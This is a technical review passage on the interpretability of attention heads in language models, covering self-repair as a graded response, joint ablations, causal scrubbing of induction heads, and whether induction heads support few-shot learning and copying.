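Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the response known as "repair" is already present in the intact model and that ablation only makes it visible, although the word suggests that a component switches on when another fails. They call a component a counterweight if its contribution to the answer rises as another component's signal weakens and falls as that signal strengthens.

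To test this, they vary the signal gradually. Each prompt has a partner with the opposite answer. If a component's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2v-a-a'}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues claim that between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

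$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

Here b is the component's contribution without the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If b is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 when the dose is 0. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the rise of 2 looks like compensation. A counterweight only needs to contribute less when the signal is stronger. Its contribution in the intact model can still be positive, as it is for the eight backups in the naming task taken together.

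The scale also shows how crude an ablation can be. If a component's activation is 6 on one prompt and 4 on its partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on the first prompt, which overshoots a full swap, and +5 on the second, which exaggerates the original signal. Replacing activations with their average gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. For name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small, the dose from this replacement fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs.

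#### What the tests covered

In their main task, Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters, judge whether a factual statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's effect on the verdict. The researchers altered these neurons and measured 81 later components, mostly neurons, chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses fairly well.

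They ran a smaller test on GPT-2 small's naming task, altering name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on 300 pairs of prompts. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The researchers did not test repeated random tokens, so whether the same law describes repair among induction heads is unknown. A test could use pairs of blocks that differ in one token, so that the head has to retrieve a different answer in each.

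Results in *Conditional Co-Ablation* support the gradual response, even though the study calls the backups "dormant". When the researchers weakened the three name movers in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' output rose by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, without the sudden jump expected if the backups worked like a switch.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour in whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, without any ablation. Strengthening or weakening the earlier layer's output changed the next layer's opposition almost in proportion. But the researchers found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi, and in the other families the MLPs seemed to do most of the correcting. The result therefore supports the idea of opposition in the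 intact model, but it doesn't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

The evidence does not establish that self-repair is *only* a standing response. Ahmad and colleagues tested their straight-line fits at doses between those they had already fitted, and curves predicted the responses there better. Responses level off beyond a full swap, and many zero-ablations fall in that range. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component might have almost no ordinary response and activate only after an ablation.

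The studies also differ on some individual heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses head 10.6 as its example of a backup because the head's direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish the head's slope from zero. However, they altered only two of the three name movers and measured the head's total effect rather than its direct contribution, so both findings could be correct.

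### Removing several heads at once

A head can contribute to a prediction even if removing it causes only a small drop. It could be one of several redundant heads, other components could compensate for its loss, or later components could already be cancelling its output. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so removing one of them still has a noticeable effect even after partial compensation. This argument is weaker for narrow tasks. In the naming task, the three name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing all three lowers it by only 0.28.

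Ablating heads together can show effects that don't appear when they are ablated one at a time. Removing the eight documented backups alone lowers the margin by 0.30, but removing them along with the name movers lowers it by 1.30. The drops from removing each of the 11 heads separately add up to 0.67.

Choosing which heads to remove together is difficult because GPT-2 small has about 17 million possible sets of four heads. The growth score avoids testing every combination. Once a researcher has chosen the first three heads, scoring the other 141 takes only 283 more runs. On a single GPU, the scoring takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B with 48 prompts. But the researcher still has to choose the first set, and a poor choice makes the results worse. For example, adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the score for finding backups from 94%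 to 74%.

Larger removals also do more general damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how far each joint removal shifted predictions on unrelated text. Removing the name movers and their documented backups shifted them by 0.09. The shift was 0.14 when the backups were replaced with the eight heads chosen by growth, and 0.86 with the next eight heads on that list. For repeated tokens, a useful joint test would be to remove heads with high induction scores and positive attributions together, then compare the fall in the margin with the sum of the falls from removing each head alone, using ordinary text as the control.

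## Do the heads found on random repeats do the same job on other text?

Because random tokens isolate the effect of repetition, they are weak evidence about what a head does on other text. From the third token of the second copy onwards, the current token and the two before it all match the first copy. A head that matches one token and a head that matches three would therefore attend to the same place and get the same induction score. They would attend differently on ordinary text, where "the" might have fifty earlier occurrences and "out of the" only two.

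### The simple account on ordinary text

Causal scrubbing, the strict test mentioned at the start, resample-ablates every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict nearly as well as before.

The best-known test of this kind on induction heads used web text and a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers kept a position only if its current token was one after which copying tends to help more than word-pair statistics do. The model's loss at these positions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, on an unrelated text. They scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 rise that it recovered.

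They began with the two-step account in its simplest form. The queries contain only the current token, the keys contain only what the previous-token head recorded, and the values contain only the token at the attended position. They tested each part alone, then all three together, and revised the hypothesis five times:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
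| Only what the simple account lists | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also everything that four first-layer heads write | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with three of those heads treated as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
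| The same, with a rule for when the previous-token head attends unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The simple account did worst on the queries. Among other things, it left out the role of the tokens before the current one, which a repeated random block is poorly suited to reveal. In every row, the combined score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores, so moderate errors in the parts produce a large combined error.

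The hypothesis that recovered 91% explains less than that figure implies, because it leaves four heads unmodified. The researchers therefore looked for more specific versions. They added the final rule because the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe.

A score of 89% is good support for the revised account in this model, at positions where copying should help. The researchers think the same heads probably do other things too, which their test didn't cover.

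### Heads with more than one job

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares a head's actual output with its average output for given types of token. When the researchers ranked heads by the size of this difference across a large body of text, heads already known for learning from context clustered at the top, but heads that track position or content also ranked highly. A strong response to context therefore isn't enough to identify a head's job without a closer look at the texts on which the head is active.

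*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad sample of text. The tool shows the texts on which a head is most active and breaks the head's attention and output into learned features. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while heads in the middle layers matched more loosely, for instance across languages, between opposites, or between the first items of two lists.

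One of these heads matched rhymes. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line matched a feature for a line break following such a sound. It then promoted a line break, as a literal induction head promotes the token it attends to, but it had matched similar sounds instead of identical tokens. The head also did ordinary induction on exact matches, so on repeated random tokens it might well look like a head that only copies literally.

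Another head had three unrelated jobs. Earlier work had described it as helping to measure line width, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the parts of a split word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. Its internal activations formed a separate cluster for each job. Even the three-job description was incomplete, because when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

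By contrast, a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions seemed to do versions of one job across different texts, which was to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. None of the texts that activated the head most contained a multiple-choice question. The researchers' best guess is that the head has this single general function, though they examined only a handful of examples.

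Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour on all text. Their case studies show that a narrow task can hide a head's unrelated jobs, and can also make a general job look specialised. However, a few chosen case studies can't show how often heads found on random repeats behave differently on other text.

### Do induction heads learn from examples?

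The main dispute about scope concerns few-shot learning, where the model has to answer a new case after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) argues that induction heads are essential to it. Crosbie and Shutova ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by their attention on repeated random tokens, then removed the top-ranked heads while the models performed quite different tasks.

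In one task, the model sees letter sequences such as "X H X H" labeled "Foo" and sequences such as "Z E W F" labeled "Bar", and must then label a new sequence. With ten examples, Llama got 91.3% right. Removing the top 1% of heads, about ten, lowered this to 59.7%, and removing the top 3% lowered it to 51.5%, close to guessing. These were the study's largest drops from removing heads. Removing random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 85.9% and 79.7%, respectively.

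The result also holds for patterns based on meaning. When the label depended on whether a pair of words was a fruit and an animal or a piece of furniture and a profession, removing 1% of heads lowered accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.2%, but removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%. On everyday language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much performance improved when the prompt included ten examples instead of none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% when the removed heads were chosen at random.

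They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. This usually did about as much damage as removing the heads in Llama, and mostly did more in InternLM. This is better evidence than removal alone because it ties the damage to a particular attention pattern.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ran similar tasks on Llama-3.1-8B but scored the two labels separately. With ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on patterned letter sequences by 75 to 77 percentage points and raised it on unpatterned sequences by 15 to 38 points. The model had become more likely to answer "no pattern". A single accuracy figure near 50% would hide this change. They also saw broken outputs as they removed more heads, so some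 of the loss may be general damage.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute most few-shot performance to other heads, called function-vector heads. These heads write a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task and inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers. A head scores high if this makes the right answer more likely.

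The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | two, with 8 and 20 billion parameters | 12, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| How they chose induction heads | attention on four copies of 50 random tokens | attention on two copies of 50 random tokens |
| Heads removed | 1% and 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Replacement | average output on unrelated prose | average output on the few-shot tasks |
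| Random control | heads from the same layers | heads from anywhere, with a separate check by layer |
| Overlap control | none | keeps the top 2% of function-vector heads |
| Tasks | letter and word patterns, two-way language judgements | 19 language tasks |

The type of ablation probably doesn't explain why they differ. Replacing a head's output with its average over few-shot prompts preserves whatever the head writes on all such prompts, which could make an induction head look less important. But Yin and Steinhardt report that their findings held when they used zeros or the output of another head instead.

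Controlling for overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads matters much more. The top 2% of each did not overlap at all in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were related. Without the control, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt more than removing random ones. When they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial damage.

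The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about heads with both high induction scores and high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt's control is strong evidence that a high induction score alone doesn't make a head important for their tasks, but it doesn't establish which behaviour matters in a head that scores high on both. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment bears on that question, but a function-vector head might need to attend to the same labels to infer the task. Blocking the induction pattern only in heads with low function-vector scores, on both sets of tasks, would help separate the explanations.

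The choice of metric also explains part of the apparent conflict with earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss improves between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. An induction head can help a model use a long document without helping it much with worked examples.

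### Training a model to copy less

In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the correct label always appears among the examples, so copying it can help. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied tasks where the answer cannot be copied from the examples. They intervened during training instead of removing heads afterwards.

The Hapax method leaves a position out of the training loss if the current token and the correct next token have already appeared side by side in the same text, so the model gets no direct training signal for copying there. The experiment compared one-billion-parameter models trained with and without this change. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model predicted 93.7% of repeated random tokens correctly, and the Hapax model predicted 13.3%. A model trained with the same number of positions left out at random reached 93.5%, so having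 fewer training positions doesn't explain the difference.

The Hapax model could still learn from examples. At the end of training, its average accuracy on 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers excluded examples that happened to share the correct answer, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so part of the ordinary model's original score had come from copying answers out of the prompt.

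This is good evidence that few-shot learning can develop without strong copying, but weaker evidence about what an ordinary trained model relies on, because a model that learns both abilities might depend on either. Accuracy was also low throughout, and the main comparison used only one random seed for each method.

Hapax dropped 31.7% of the training tokens because they completed a pair already present in the same text. Ordinary training text therefore offers many chances to copy, even without an artificially repeated block.

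The trained models also show that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. On repeated random tokens, Şahin and colleagues found that 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads had an induction score above 0.8, while only one did in the Hapax model. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in each model, six in the Hapax model and two in the ordinary model suppressed the correct token.

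### Two ways to copy a word

A model can use different heads to copy different kinds of text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* ranks heads in two ways, by inserting each head's output into a prompt that lacks the repeated material. A token-copying head raises the probability of the next random token, while a word-copying head raises the probability of the *second* token of an upcoming word. This suggests that the word-copying head's output represents the whole word.

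The researchers then removed the top heads by replacing their outputs with averages while the model completed lists. In Llama-2-7B, removing token-copying heads ruined the model's ability to copy random tokens but left translation, synonyms and opposites largely intact. Removing word-copying heads made the model worse at those three tasks, while its copying of random tokens stayed intact. The model could still copy lists of English words after either removal, because either group of heads can copy them.

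A head can therefore be necessary on random tokens but not on English, because random tokens have no meaning for a word-copying head to use. After the researchers removed 32 token-copying heads and prompted the model to copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased the sentence, changing "in many cases" to "many times" and rearranging the rest. When given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8B wrote an equivalent one-line version. The division between token-copying and word-copying heads was similar in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B but less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

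Word-copying heads are related to function-vector heads, and in both Llama models the same head ranks first on both measures, but as groups they do different things. The researchers took the word-copying heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into one translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". Inserting function-vector heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another changed the language of the answer but kept the word.

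According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Yin and Steinhardt may have found this result because heads that copy token by token are probably less useful for learning from examples than heads that carry a word's meaning or the nature of the task.

### Recalling a list in order

Ordered recall is closer to the original task, so a head's role should carry over more easily. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* shows models 500 common English words in random order, then repeats the word in the middle. An induction head should raise the probability of the word that originally came next. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave that word the highest probability, while Llama showed only a slight preference for it.

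Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores generally weakened the preference where it existed. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the next word's probability was 4.3% with one such head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed, while removing 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%. Removing high-scoring and random heads did not have such different effects in every model. In the base version of Gemma, the probability fell from 7.1% to 0.2% without the high-scoring heads, but also to 0.5% without the random ones.

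The researchers also gave models ten study lists of 14 letters, with the first nine already copied out, and measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with the correct next letter. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, removing the top 50 heads lowered this rate from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90. With 100 heads removed, the rate was 0.12 for the top heads and 0.21 for random heads, which is too close to support a specific role for the top heads. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, removing 100 random heads did more damage than removing the top 100.

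There is also some doubt about which heads the study removed. It reports an average induction score of 0.34 across all heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. The two studies may have scaled their scores differently, or they may have ranked different heads highest.

The evidence is more consistent on structured synthetic sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell to chance in the 0.5B and 1.5B models and dropped severely in the 3B model. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These sequences are still artificial, and the check on natural language used a simple sentence construction.

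### Which claims carry over

Researchers sometimes use random repeats to rule out a role for a head. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads passed thresholds for both attention and direct logit attribution on repeated random tokens, and the opinion heads were not among them. This is reasonable evidence against literal copying, but a head that matches only on meaning could fail the same test. A second experiment adds evidence, because the same heads also carried an opinion that shared no tokens with the answer.

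Claims about what a head does on other text each need a different test:

| Claim about a head found on random repeats | Outlook on other text | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It helps copy exact sequences | Good for meaningless text, weaker for English | Remove it on both kinds of text, along with other heads that could copy |
| It matches only the current token | Poor, even in a two-layer model | Use text where one-token and three-token matches point to different places |
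| It drives few-shot learning | Doubtful above a billion parameters | Remove it but keep function-vector heads, on tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt |
| It does nothing but copy | Unknown for most heads | Sample the full range of text on which it is active |

The balance between types of head changes with model size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, but the difference between their effects grew in larger models. The largest model in any of these ablation studies has 20 billion parameters, so to support a claim about a larger one, a researcher would have to find the heads in that model and repeat the removals on the text that the claim is about.
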